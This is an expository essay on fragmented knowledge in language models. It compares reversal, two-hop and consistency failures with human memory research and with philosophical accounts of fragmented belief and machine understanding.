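Consistency across wordings improves more clearly with size. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 3 on paraphrased questions, with random sampling turned off. The table shows the share of questions whose grade (right, wrong or, for factual questions, no attempt) changed with the wording. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

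| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% |
| 4 billion | 43.1% | 47.4% | 23.1% |
| 8 billion | 35.6% | 31.4% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion | 38.5% | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

The trend is clear in mathematics but weaker for facts. On SimpleQA, the smallest model looks the most stable because it got no answers right. Two different wrong names receive the same grade, so these figures understate how much the answers varied.

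A model can even become less consistent as it learns. If it answered five wordings of a question independently, each correctly with probability p, the chance of it getting some right and others wrong would be 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This is 23% when p is 0.05, 94% when p is 0.5 and 23% again when p is 0.95. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 models. Models of middling ability tended to have the widest gap between the number of questions they answered correctly under at least one wording and the number they answered correctly under all of them.

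*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. But among smaller models, the less capable ones tended to be more consistent, because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

Coverage could also explain part of the improvement, since more text means more wordings of each fact. Written reasoning made the Qwen models more accurate and more consistent, though much instability remained. Because this reasoning doesn't change the weights, it is a separate kind of growth.

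### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could measure u directly by mixing invented facts into ordinary pretraining text:

1. Invent 100,000 people and assign the facts about them at random to a covered group or an uncovered group.
2. State every fact in one direction and in many wordings. For the covered group, add reversed statements and combinations with other facts. For the uncovered group, add neither, and keep facts that a question will later combine in separate documents.
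3. Train models of several sizes on the same text, and compare only models that recall the single facts equally well.
4. Test both groups on reversals and two-hop questions, without written reasoning.
5. Change one other thing at a time: the amount of ordinary text, the later training, and finally the permission to reason in writing.

If more parameters alone improve integration, accuracy on the uncovered group should rise with model size in step 4. If they only help models learn what the text states, accuracy should rise on the covered group and stay flat on the uncovered one.

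A third possible result in step 5 is that accuracy on the uncovered group rises when the model reads more about *other* people and things, even though the text about the uncovered group stays the same. The model would then have learned from examples a general way to reverse or combine facts, and more data would have produced real integration. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer did something like this when it combined pairs of facts it had never seen together, although it had seen each fact in other combinations.

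If a model correctly reverses a fact that its training data states in only one direction, researchers could then change the fact in that direction and check whether the reverse changes too. This would help show whether the model had worked out the reverse and stored it as a second copy.

Karmim and colleagues' division of people into two groups is close to this design, but they only tested models up to 774 million parameters. Berglund and colleagues tested models up to 175 billion parameters, but they used only 30 facts in each group and fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Allen-Zhu spent roughly $100,000 on a single run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, so a large laboratory could afford the full comparison at that scale, but most university groups would have to use smaller models.

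## How connected is human memory?

Whether a model's gaps are remarkable depends partly on how well people do on similar tasks. Psychologists have studied forward and backward recall since the nineteenth century, and have also found cases in which people keep related knowledge separate.

### Word pairs

In a *paired-associate* experiment, people study random pairs of words, such as "journey" and "worship". The experimenter then shows one word from each pair and asks for the other. The cue is the first word of the pair in a forward test and the second in a backward test.

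According to a view that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, people who learn a pair of words form two links, one in each direction, and either link can become stronger without the other. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued instead for *associative symmetry*, the idea that people store the pair as a single unit, which either word can bring back.

Earlier experiments had often found better forward recall. Asch and Ebenholtz attributed this to practice, because participants had to repeatedly produce the second word of each pair but not the first. Coda-Forno and colleagues found an extreme version of this effect in language models, which could not name an entity at all unless training had made them predict it.

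*Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reviews the dispute and points out weaknesses in Asch and Ebenholtz's evidence. Their main comparison used only 96 observations, and participants had enough time to rehearse each pair in both orders. In later experiments with common words, recall was nevertheless about equally accurate in both directions.

But equal averages are consistent with both views. Suppose someone recalls six pairs out of ten in each direction. If each pair is a single unit, they should recall the same six both times. If the two links are independent, they should recall only 3.6 pairs in both directions, on average (10 × 0.6 × 0.6).

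Kahana therefore tested every pair twice. Fifteen students studied lists of 12 noun pairs, each of which appeared one, three or five times for two seconds. The two tests of a pair went either in the same direction or in opposite directions, with a distracting task before each test. A statistic called Yule's Q measures how well success on one test predicts success on the other:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

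Here a is the number of pairs a student recalled on both tests, b the number recalled only on the first, c the number recalled only on the second, and d the number recalled on neither. Q is 0 if the two results are independent, and its maximum is 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward recall on the first test | 56.9% |
| Backward recall on the first test | 56.5% |
| Average Q, both tests in the same direction | 0.88 |
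| Average Q, tests in opposite directions | 0.91 |

Success in one direction predicted success in the other just as well as it predicted success on a repeat of the same test. If the two directions were independent links, Q would have been much lower for tests in opposite directions, so Kahana concludes that they are either a single association or two very closely correlated ones.

Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can make memory look more symmetric than it is. People with good memories tend to do well on both tests, and easy pairs tend to be remembered on both. Kahana calculated Q separately for each student, which accounts for differences between students but not between pairs. The students also did slightly better on the second test when it repeated the direction of the first, so at least part of what they learned from the first test seems to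 have depended on direction.

The result may also hold only for words that are unrelated in meaning. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had participants learn 30 unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", and 30 related ones, such as "hunter" and "forest". They tested each pair up to eight times, switching direction each time and showing the correct answer afterwards. With unrelated pairs, accuracy and speed improved on every test, as they should if practice in either direction strengthens a single association. With related pairs, performance improved only on tests that repeated a direction participants had already practised.

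Popov and colleagues conclude that people store each direction of a related pair separately. One reason may be that meaningful relations often have a direction. For example, a teacher works at a school, but not the reverse. Facts are more like these related pairs than like an unrelated pair such as "baker" and "mountain", so Kahana's symmetry may not extend to them. Still, the participants learned to recall the related pairs in both directions.

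### Lists and the alphabet

When people learn a sequence, they recall it clearly better forwards than backwards. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found this for lists and even for groups of three words. People also tend to move forwards when they can recall a list in any order. According to Kahana, after naming one word they are about twice as likely to continue with the word that followed it in the list as with the word that came before.

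For example, most adults have known the alphabet since childhood and can say at once which letter follows R. But to say which letter comes before R, many start a few letters earlier and recite forwards. GPT-4 also found the preceding Bible verse without recalling in reverse.

A sentence is also a sequence, and an ordinary language model learns everything from sequences. Someone who has memorised the alphabet may therefore be a better human comparison for such a model than someone who has studied a pair of words. But people who read that Daphne Barrington directed a film usually remember what the sentence was about without memorising it, and can often name her later when someone mentions the film.

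### People and monkeys

Learning an association in one direction does not always teach the reverse. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023) spent three days teaching 31 people and two macaques four pairs, each a picture and a spoken nonsense word. Two pairs always began with the picture and two with the word, so that a change of order would not be surprising in itself.

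The researchers then scanned the participants' brains while presenting the pairs again. Most trials repeated the familiar pairs, but some paired a picture or word with the wrong partner, and some reversed the order. If a wrong partner produces more brain activity than the right one, the participant must have learned which items belong together.

In people, wrong partners produced extra activity in both orders, with no significant difference between the two. The macaques showed no reliable sign of learning after three days, so the researchers trained them for two more weeks. After that, wrong partners produced extra activity only in the trained order.

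A second experiment used abstract shapes instead of words and gave the macaques larger rewards for some pairs. Three macaques now learned the pairs within three days, but again only in the trained order. Human participants also rated how familiar each pair seemed. They rated the correct pairs in reverse order as much more familiar than the wrong pairs, even though they had seen the reversed pairs no more often.

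The evidence for the human result is stronger than the evidence for a difference between species. The experiments used only two and three macaques, and the journal's editors called the evidence from them incomplete because humans and macaques differ in how they learn and what they have experienced. Behavioural studies also suggest a difference, though. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 baboons learned two pairs of shapes with over 80% accuracy. When the order changed, their accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a few animals, including a sea lion, have reversed associations after extensive training.

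Infants of four to five months already show signs of reversing associations, so people seem to have this tendency before they can speak. People appear to assume that associations work in both directions, although a picture that always precedes a sound need not also follow it. The assumption is useful for names and other symbols, because people have to go from word to meaning when they listen and from meaning to word when they speak. Language models see many names and descriptions in both orders during training, but standard training still does not lead them to reverse new facts.

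### Experts who contradict themselves

People can also hold two bodies of knowledge about the same subject and use only one at a time, which Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues call *knowledge partitioning*. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced firefighters to predict how simulated bush fires would spread. Fires tend to spread uphill and with the wind, so when the wind blows downhill, a fire's direction depends on whether the slope or the wind has the stronger effect.

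The firefighters knew the wind and the slope in each case. They also knew whether the fire was one to bring under control or a *back-burn*, which firefighters light in the path of another fire to use up its fuel. This label doesn't affect how a fire spreads, yet the firefighters expected the same fire to spread uphill against the wind when it was labelled a back-burn and downhill with the wind when it was labelled one to control.

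Their experience explains the contradiction. Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters more, but most fires they have to control occur in strong winds. Each set of expectations is usually right in its own setting. The firefighters went wrong by choosing between them based on the label, even though they already had the information that mattered.

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang reproduced this in 2002 with non-experts. As a downhill wind gets stronger, it first slows a fire moving uphill and then drives the fire downhill faster and faster, so a graph of the fire's speed against wind strength is U-shaped. Participants learned the falling half of the curve mostly under the label "back-burn" and the rising half mostly under "to be controlled". The researchers then tested each label with winds from the other half. Under each label, participants answered much like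 people who had learned only that label's half.

In *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), participants sorted items into two categories while a cue showed which part of the complicated boundary between them was relevant. A significant proportion of participants learned a separate rule for each cue. When these participants used one rule, the knowledge they had shown under the other cue did not affect their answers.

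In later experiments, however, the partitioning disappeared when people learned the task quickly and became very good at it. People may divide a problem because it is easier to learn in parts, and the division then causes errors only when a case involves more than one part. Slocum and colleagues' model similarly switched between two laws of gravity depending on the task. Unlike the firefighters' two sets of expectations, though, the model's two laws could not both be right in their usual settings.

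### Corrections and false questions

A person can accept a correction and still reason from the information it corrected. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this *continued influence effect* in 1994. Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that gas cylinders and cans of oil paint were in a closet where the fire had started. A later message said the closet had been empty.

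The participants then answered questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what might have caused the explosions. Even people who remembered the correction often mentioned the paint or gas. They did so as often when the correction came immediately as when it came later, after they had more time to draw conclusions from the original message. So people can draw new conclusions from information they know to be wrong, as well as forget to revise old ones.

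Participants referred to the paint and gas less often when the messages also mentioned evidence of another cause, arson, than when they only withdrew the first one. People seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. Some participants may also have reasonably doubted the correction, because the experiment gave them two conflicting reports and no way to check which was true.

The effect resembles the ripple failures in edited models, though the errors often differ. Johnson and Seifert's participants returned to the old cause, while Cohen and colleagues' edited model usually did not give the old answer.

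The *Moses illusion* is a simpler failure to use knowledge. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" They warned participants that a question might contain a mistake, and had them read each question aloud so that they could not skip the name. About four in five of those who knew that Noah built the Ark still answered "two".

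People do notice when the question names someone unrelated to the story, such as Richard Nixon. They miss Moses because, like Noah, he is a biblical figure associated with water and a divine command. Readers seem to accept a question if it roughly matches what they remember, without comparing every detail. They also see their mistake at once when someone points it out. The illusion is therefore better evidence of incomplete checking than of separate stores for Moses and Noah.

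### Theories of fragmented belief

Philosophers developed the idea of *fragmented belief* to explain how sensible people can hold conflicting beliefs or fail to see what follows from their beliefs. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so if the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees apart and the third belief was false.

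Lewis attributed the inconsistency to two overlapping fragments of belief, which he used in different situations. One included the direction of the street, the other included that of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis never used all three beliefs together, so he had no reason to draw absurd conclusions. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

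In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker used fragments to solve a different problem, which is how people can learn by deduction. He describes a state of belief as the set of possible situations that a person has not ruled out, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. If someone has only one such state and believes both that Barrington directed the film and that Verrill composed its music, they automatically believe that Barrington's film has music by Verrill. More generally, they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so they could never learn anything by deduction.

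Stalnaker answers that one person can have several belief states, each of which guides different actions. The fact about Barrington may belong to one and the fact about Verrill to another, and deduction partly consists of combining these states. This account fits people who know two facts but have not connected them. It explains less about someone who has all the rules of chess in mind at once and still can't say whether White can force a win, because that failure doesn't come from holding the rules in separate belief states.

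Elga and Rayo tie information to tasks instead. In their view, we can't predict what people will do just by listing the information they have. We also have to say what each piece of information is available *for*, which they set out in an *access table*. For someone who knows how to spell "dreamt", part of the table might look like this:

| Task | Is the information available? |
|---|---|
| Write the word "dreamt" | Yes |
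| Say whether "dreamt" ends in "mt" | Yes |
| Name an English word that ends in "mt" | Not at first |

This case differs from Lewis's because none of the beliefs contradict each other. The person can get from the word to its ending more easily than from the ending to the word, and a reversal failure in a model has the same form. On this account, when people finally think of "dreamt", a fact about spelling that they already knew becomes available for another task.

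One objection is that fragments can explain too much. Whenever a person uses information in one situation but not another, a philosopher can add a fragment or a row to the table, so the account fits every possible pattern of behaviour and predicts none. In "Against Fragmentation" (2014), Aaron Norby similarly doubts that the theory explains as much as its supporters suppose.

Supporters can reply that the theory makes predictions once other evidence shows where the boundaries are. Lewandowsky and co-workers chose the labels before their laboratory experiment and could predict which half of the curve participants would rely on under each label. The row for "mt" also fits a more general fact about memory, that people find words more easily from their first letters than from later ones, so we would expect trouble with other questions about word endings too. Without such evidence, calling a person's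 beliefs or a language model's knowledge fragmented only redescribes the failure.

### People and models compared

Most human recall experiments use short lists that people learned minutes earlier, whereas the main tests of reversal in models use stored knowledge. People who have just studied a list may still remember reading it, which makes the list more like text in a model's prompt. Models reverse facts in their prompts almost perfectly, so Kahana's results don't show that people would do far better than models at reversing facts they learned long ago.

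A fairer experiment would teach people invented facts in one order over several weeks, among many other facts, and test their recall in the opposite order months later. The experiments with firefighters and the Moses question show people failing to apply long-standing knowledge to a problem or a question, but they don't test whether people can recall a fact in reverse.

Even allowing for this, the human and model failures seem to differ in degree. Participants in Popov and colleagues' study learned to recall related pairs in both directions, even though practice in one direction did not help the other. The models in Berglund and colleagues' study recalled almost none of their newly learned facts in reverse. The contrast is smaller for well-known facts, which current models recall only modestly worse in reverse.

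People are sometimes aware of a gap in what they can recall. Someone who can't think of a word ending in "mt" may suspect that there is one and keep looking. In 1965, Joseph Hart asked people who had failed to answer a question whether they would recognise the answer in a list. Their predictions were better than chance, which suggests that they could partly tell what they knew but couldn't retrieve. In Wu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models' stated confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. But these are different measures, and people often have no sense of a gap. The firefighters were unaware that they had given two answers to one problem, and most people who answer the Moses question feel no doubt.

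Both people and models can overcome some gaps by thinking. A person may run through verbs in the past tense until "dreamt" comes up, and written reasoning helps models with reverse questions. People can also keep what they work out. Lewis compared his beliefs about Princeton, corrected them, and could use the corrected directions from then on. Written reasoning does not change a model's weights, so the model has to find the connection again in the next conversation unless someone saves the result or uses it for further training. People's corrections do not always last, though. Some of Johnson and Seifert's participants still blamed the paint even though they remembered that the closet was empty.

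## Can a system with fragmented knowledge understand a subject?

People forget facts and contradict themselves, yet many of them clearly understand law or chemistry. To show that a language model's failures are more damaging, a sceptic could argue as follows:

1. To understand a subject, a system must grasp how its parts relate to each other.
2. Language models fail tests that depend on such relations.
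3. A system that fails these tests does not grasp the relations.
4. Therefore, language models do not understand the subjects whose facts they can state.

### Which connections matter

Few philosophers reject the first premise outright, although Khalifa thinks that connections usually accompany understanding without being its core. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) starts from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, and adds that understanding seems to come in degrees, because one person can see more connections than another. If so, a few missing connections show only that a model understands a subject less well. The sceptic has to show that a model lacks so many connections, or such central ones, that it hardly understands the subject at all.

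The second premise covers very different results. Reversal tests involve only a single fact. Two-hop questions test connections between facts, but the connections are often arbitrary. A chemist is no worse at chemistry for being unable to name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death (86). Understanding chemistry involves knowing, for example, how an atom's outer electrons affect the compounds it forms, and the main tests of reversal, editing and two-hop recall hardly cover this.

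Experimenters use arbitrary facts so that a model cannot guess the answers. The results are also indirect evidence about understanding. If a model had no general way to join facts, it would have to learn each explanatory connection in chemistry as a separate fact, and Kelp's litmus example shows why that would not be enough. But models fail almost completely only on newly taught facts seen in a single form. They do much better on well-known facts, so the conclusion cannot apply equally to every model and subject.

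### What a failed test shows

The third premise moves from what a model does to what it grasps. Whether that step is safe depends on what understanding consists in. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses a formula, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time:

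d = ½gt²

EQUATION ignores air resistance and gets only 76% right. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what is inside a system, such as its representations. EQUATION understands falling objects better on this account, because it represents how distance depends on time. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what a system can do. LOOK-UP scores higher, but it can't answer for a time that isn't in its table, so EQUATION may still have the more general ability.

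If understanding is an ability, a model that cannot combine two facts lacks part of what understanding requires. The failure is only indirect evidence of a lack of understanding if understanding depends instead on internal structure. Chen and colleagues also discuss two other possible requirements, the right causal history and conscious experience. Testing whether a model can connect facts cannot settle whether it meets either requirement.

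Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. They point out that children invent things, give irrelevant answers and cry over an imaginary friend, but nobody doubts that children have minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memory who decide that humans have no minds because we cannot recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

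These examples work well against the claim that a model's errors prove it has no mind. They help less with the narrower question of whether the model understands a subject. A pupil who fails every chemistry test obviously has a mind, but probably doesn't understand chemistry.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) suggest that people developed the concept of understanding to work out whom to trust and learn from. We seldom see enough of a doctor's record to know how they would handle an unusual case, so we look for signs of a well-organised grasp of medicine. A doctor who does well in routine cases but fails erratically in others seems to lack that grasp, which is why failures count as evidence about understanding. People who understand a subject also make mistakes, but their mistakes tend to follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their understanding.

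The reversal failure is also very regular, but its pattern reflects the order of words in the training text. A student who ignores air resistance makes errors that follow from a simplified picture of falling objects. No simplified picture of families would lead someone to know who Tom Cruise's mother is but not who her son is.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann list four ways in which a model can contain a good method for a task and still fail:

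- *Dormancy*: the question does not activate the method.
- *Misrecruitment*: the model applies the method wrongly, like the taxi network that had an accurate map but lost track of its own position.
- *Interference*: less reliable mechanisms outweigh the good one.
- *Too little computation*: the model has to answer before it can finish the work.

Interference between mechanisms can be hard to detect from a model's outputs. In one experiment, researchers found a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones. Other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. In another experiment, on matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

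The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it is more plausible for newly taught facts. Neither Berglund and colleagues nor Balesni and colleagues found a clear trace of the missing connection in their models' probabilities. The simpler explanation is that the models had not formed the connection, although a bias towards other answers could have hidden a weak trace.

A model's successes can also mislead us about what it understands. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that reliably judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, but did so partly from the actors' names. Replacing a name often reversed its judgment.

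### Fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) accepts that neural networks often have a piecemeal grasp of a subject but denies that this rules out understanding. Under Freeborn's definition, a system has *systematic understanding* if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in its target, the parts of the model correspond to the target in a stable way, and the system uses the model to make reliable predictions. A system that has only memorised its data has no systematic understanding, but beyond that point understanding comes in degrees.

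Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but with a *fractured* understanding, because they rely on many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. The argument concerns neural networks in general, and Freeborn thinks language models need separate treatment because we would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

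Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, compares three students of arithmetic. The first memorises sums such as 7 + 5 = 12, which tells her nothing about 8 + 5. The second knows the general procedure for adding, and the third also knows why it works. Networks tend to end up like the first student for three reasons:

- A large network can fit its data in many ways. It can even memorise labels that researchers have assigned at random.
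- Training changes the weights in small steps, so it usually finds separate solutions for separate cases before it finds a general rule.
- Once the network gets the training examples right, the basic training objective gives it no reason to reorganise what it has learned.

Some networks do learn the general rule. In *modular arithmetic*, numbers start again after a fixed limit, as on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. A small transformer trained on such sums first memorised its examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%. It had replaced the memorised answers with a single method that treats addition as rotation, which on a 12-hour clock would cover all 144 possible sums.

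Freeborn identifies two conditions for this change. The subject must contain a simple regularity, and training must favour simple solutions. Here the researchers used *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, without which the network kept its memorised answers. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann express the balance between prediction and simplicity as a quantity to minimise:

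L(data | model) + λ × L(model)

L(model) is the length of the shortest description of the model, and L(data | model) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data. The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. A list of all 144 sums and a general rule both predict the data perfectly, so they score equally well when λ is 0. When λ is greater than 0, the rule scores better as long as its description is shorter.

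Much factual knowledge contains no such regularity. No rule predicts that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, so a model or a person has to store that fact separately. But some regularities apply across facts. For example, if someone directed a film, then the film's director is that person. This rule covers every director, and a model that needs separate training for each reversal has a fractured grasp of it in Freeborn's sense.

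### The relay jury

Queloz and Beckmann think "fractured" is the wrong word. They imagine a jury that deliberates for several days, with new jurors every morning. Each group leaves notes on a large table for the next. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. If some jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their work. Nobody presides or sees the whole case, but the jury still reaches a single verdict.

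In this analogy, each day's jurors stand for a layer of a language model, and the notes stand for the features in the internal state that the layers read and add to. Jurors who carry out one procedure over several days represent a circuit, and the verdict is the next token. Queloz and Beckmann call this kind of organisation *polyphony*. They object that "fractured" suggests a lost unity, whereas the relay jury has its own kind of unity. Polyphony also saves effort through quick rules of thumb and allows several mechanisms to correct or replace one another.

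They still think it is worth asking what models understand. Suppose a model suggests an unexpected diagnosis for a puzzling patient. The doctor can't rely on the model's 95% score on a medical test to decide whether to trust this answer, since the model may have used shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. The doctor needs to know whether it followed the links between causes, symptoms and treatments or only matched medical phrases. They argue that describing this difference in purely statistical terms only renames the distinction between understanding and parroting.

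By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from *sound circuitry*, meaning internal mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject well enough to be reliable. The case must activate this circuitry, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. They distinguish the *depth* of understanding, which grows as the circuitry becomes more accurate and general, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the circuitry determines what the model does.

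In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked which other symptom to check for, it suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, Claude's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of an alternative diagnosis. Claude had therefore used the diagnosis to reach its answer, which is a reason to trust it in similar cases but not in medicine generally.

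Their earlier account, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguishes three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model connects different descriptions of one thing, as with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it connects concepts in ways that match the facts, such as Michael Jordan with basketball.
- *Principled understanding*: it has a general procedure that covers many facts, like the method for modular arithmetic.

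Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model can reach different levels of understanding in different tasks while still using crude shortcuts. Fragmented knowledge of particular facts is mainly a weakness at the second level. A model may have a clear concept of a mother and a general grasp of family relationships but be unable to identify a particular mother's child.

Freeborn agrees with Queloz and Beckmann about much of the evidence but disagrees about how much unity matters. Suppose a model stores a fact in two places and both copies are reliable. Freeborn would consider the model's grasp less unified than it would be with one copy. Queloz and Beckmann would say the duplication need not matter, because either copy can produce a trustworthy answer. The two views differ in practice when a correction reaches only one copy. Queloz and Beckmann can then say that the model has a weaker hold on the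 fact, but only if the cases for which we trust the model include corrections.

Queloz and Beckmann's account also allows a system to have some of the abilities that make up understanding without the others. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" and, when asked, said correctly that the two words do not rhyme. The paper calls this *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model did have some understanding, since it could explain the scheme and recognise a mistake.

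A sceptic can accept this and still say that understanding rhyme includes using one's knowledge of it to write a poem. Queloz and Beckmann would not claim that GPT-4o met this standard. They acknowledge that they are adapting a concept made for people, whose abilities usually go together. Their definition may be a better guide to when a model's output is trustworthy, but satisfying it does not show that a model grasps a subject as a connected whole.

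### Does a model believe what it says?

Cappelen and Dever observe that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, we naturally say that it understood the question and answered it. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever think we have good reason to take this description literally, because we reliably identify such acts in everyday life. They then argue from holism that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, which in turn require others, so anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions must accept that it has the whole network. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

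The same holism can support the opposite conclusion. If answering requires a network of beliefs, and tests show that ChatGPT lacks one, then it only seems to answer. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether we are more confident in the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions or in the test results. Cappelen and Dever trust the observation and reply that people also reason badly and behave irrationally. But even if ChatGPT has beliefs about chemistry, it might understand chemistry poorly, as many people do.

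Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have the representations. For example, an Othello network trained on games with three of the four possible opening moves did equally well on games that began with the fourth, so it had not simply memorised games. They leave open whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Its behaviour in games suggests that they might be, but isn't conclusive.

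*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes *dispositionalism*, the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Stability matters especially on this view, because a model that names Amsterdam as Adriaan Pauw's birthplace under one wording and Madagascar under another has only some of the dispositions that belief requires.

Stalnaker, who defended dispositionalism, also held that a person can have several belief states that guide different actions. On his view, answers that vary systematically with the task, like those of Slocum and colleagues' model with two laws of gravity, may show fragmented belief. Answers that vary at random when the same question is repeated are better evidence that the model has no settled belief than that its beliefs are fragmented.

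A belief should also change when there is good evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Grace Helton's argument that a state which cannot change in this way is not a belief. Slocum and colleagues' models partly meet this condition, since detailed evidence changed many of their answers but contradictions often did not.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like. Millière and Buckner explain them as follows:

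- *Accuracy*: the state tracks the truth.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent with the model's other states of this kind.
- *Uniformity*: one decoding method works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it produces an answer.

The model with two laws of gravity used the false law, but its states were neither accurate nor coherent. Fragmented knowledge generally threatens coherence, because separate pieces can conflict without affecting each other. But a model that met all four conditions could still lack understanding. In Kelp's example, a person with four facts in four languages has true and consistent beliefs, but the beliefs do not support one another.

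Doubts about whether language models have beliefs are most serious for accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, since philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. Chen and colleagues suggest that those accounts could apply to machines if the accounts accepted representations with the right causal or explanatory content in place of beliefs.

### Which system is under test?

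A question such as "Does GPT-5 understand chemistry?" can concern several different systems. Chen and colleagues distinguish four:

- a *base system*, such as transformers in general;
- a *trained system*, such as one version of GPT-5;
- an *embedded system*, which is a trained system with access to something else, such as the internet or a person's step-by-step prompts;
- a *distributed system*, in which we judge the model and its resources, or the model and its user, as a single unit.

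Evidence about one kind of system may not apply to another. The failure of small models to reverse facts doesn't show that every transformer must fail, and we learn little about a chatbot's weights when it looks up an answer on the web.

The most important comparison for fragmented knowledge is between a model answering from its weights alone, the same model reasoning in writing, and the same model with relevant documents in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues' models could usually combine invented facts when they reasoned in writing. On reversals, reasoning helped Chaudhry and colleagues' model much less than having the facts in its prompt did.

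It seems fair to credit a model with what it can do in writing, just as we credit a mathematician with understanding a proof even if she needs paper. As further evidence, Queloz and Beckmann cite Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who found that a base model's internal activity already contained the patterns for planning, checking and backtracking that appear in a reasoning model's written steps. A simple classifier that chose which step came next closed most of the performance gap between the two models. The base model could perform the individual steps but was poor at choosing when to use them.

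Documents are different because someone else may already have connected the facts in them. A model can repeat a textbook's explanation of why sodium reacts with chlorine without understanding it. But if the documents supply only separate facts, a model that works out how they are related deserves credit for making the connection.

Understanding something also differs from being able to work it out. If Kelp's person could translate all four reports into one language within a minute, they would be ready to understand the litmus test but would not understand it until they had done the translation. A model that joins two facts in writing is in a similar position, except that it usually loses the result when the conversation ends. On Kelp's account, the weights alone therefore lack the understanding that the model may temporarily reach by writing. Grimm's account makes it easier to attribute understanding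 to the weights, because Grimm treats understanding as an ability, and people often need several steps to use an ability.

### Is the standard too human?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can be biased against models in two ways. *Auxiliary oversight* is overlooking a factor that stops a model from showing what it can do, for example by forbidding written reasoning and then treating a wrong answer as proof of missing knowledge. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a model's way of doing something just because people do it differently.

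The second charge applies to anyone who insists a model must store each fact once and use the same mechanism for every question about it. People might not meet that requirement either. Queloz and Beckmann point out that different pathways in the brain can support the same ability, so one can take over when another fails.

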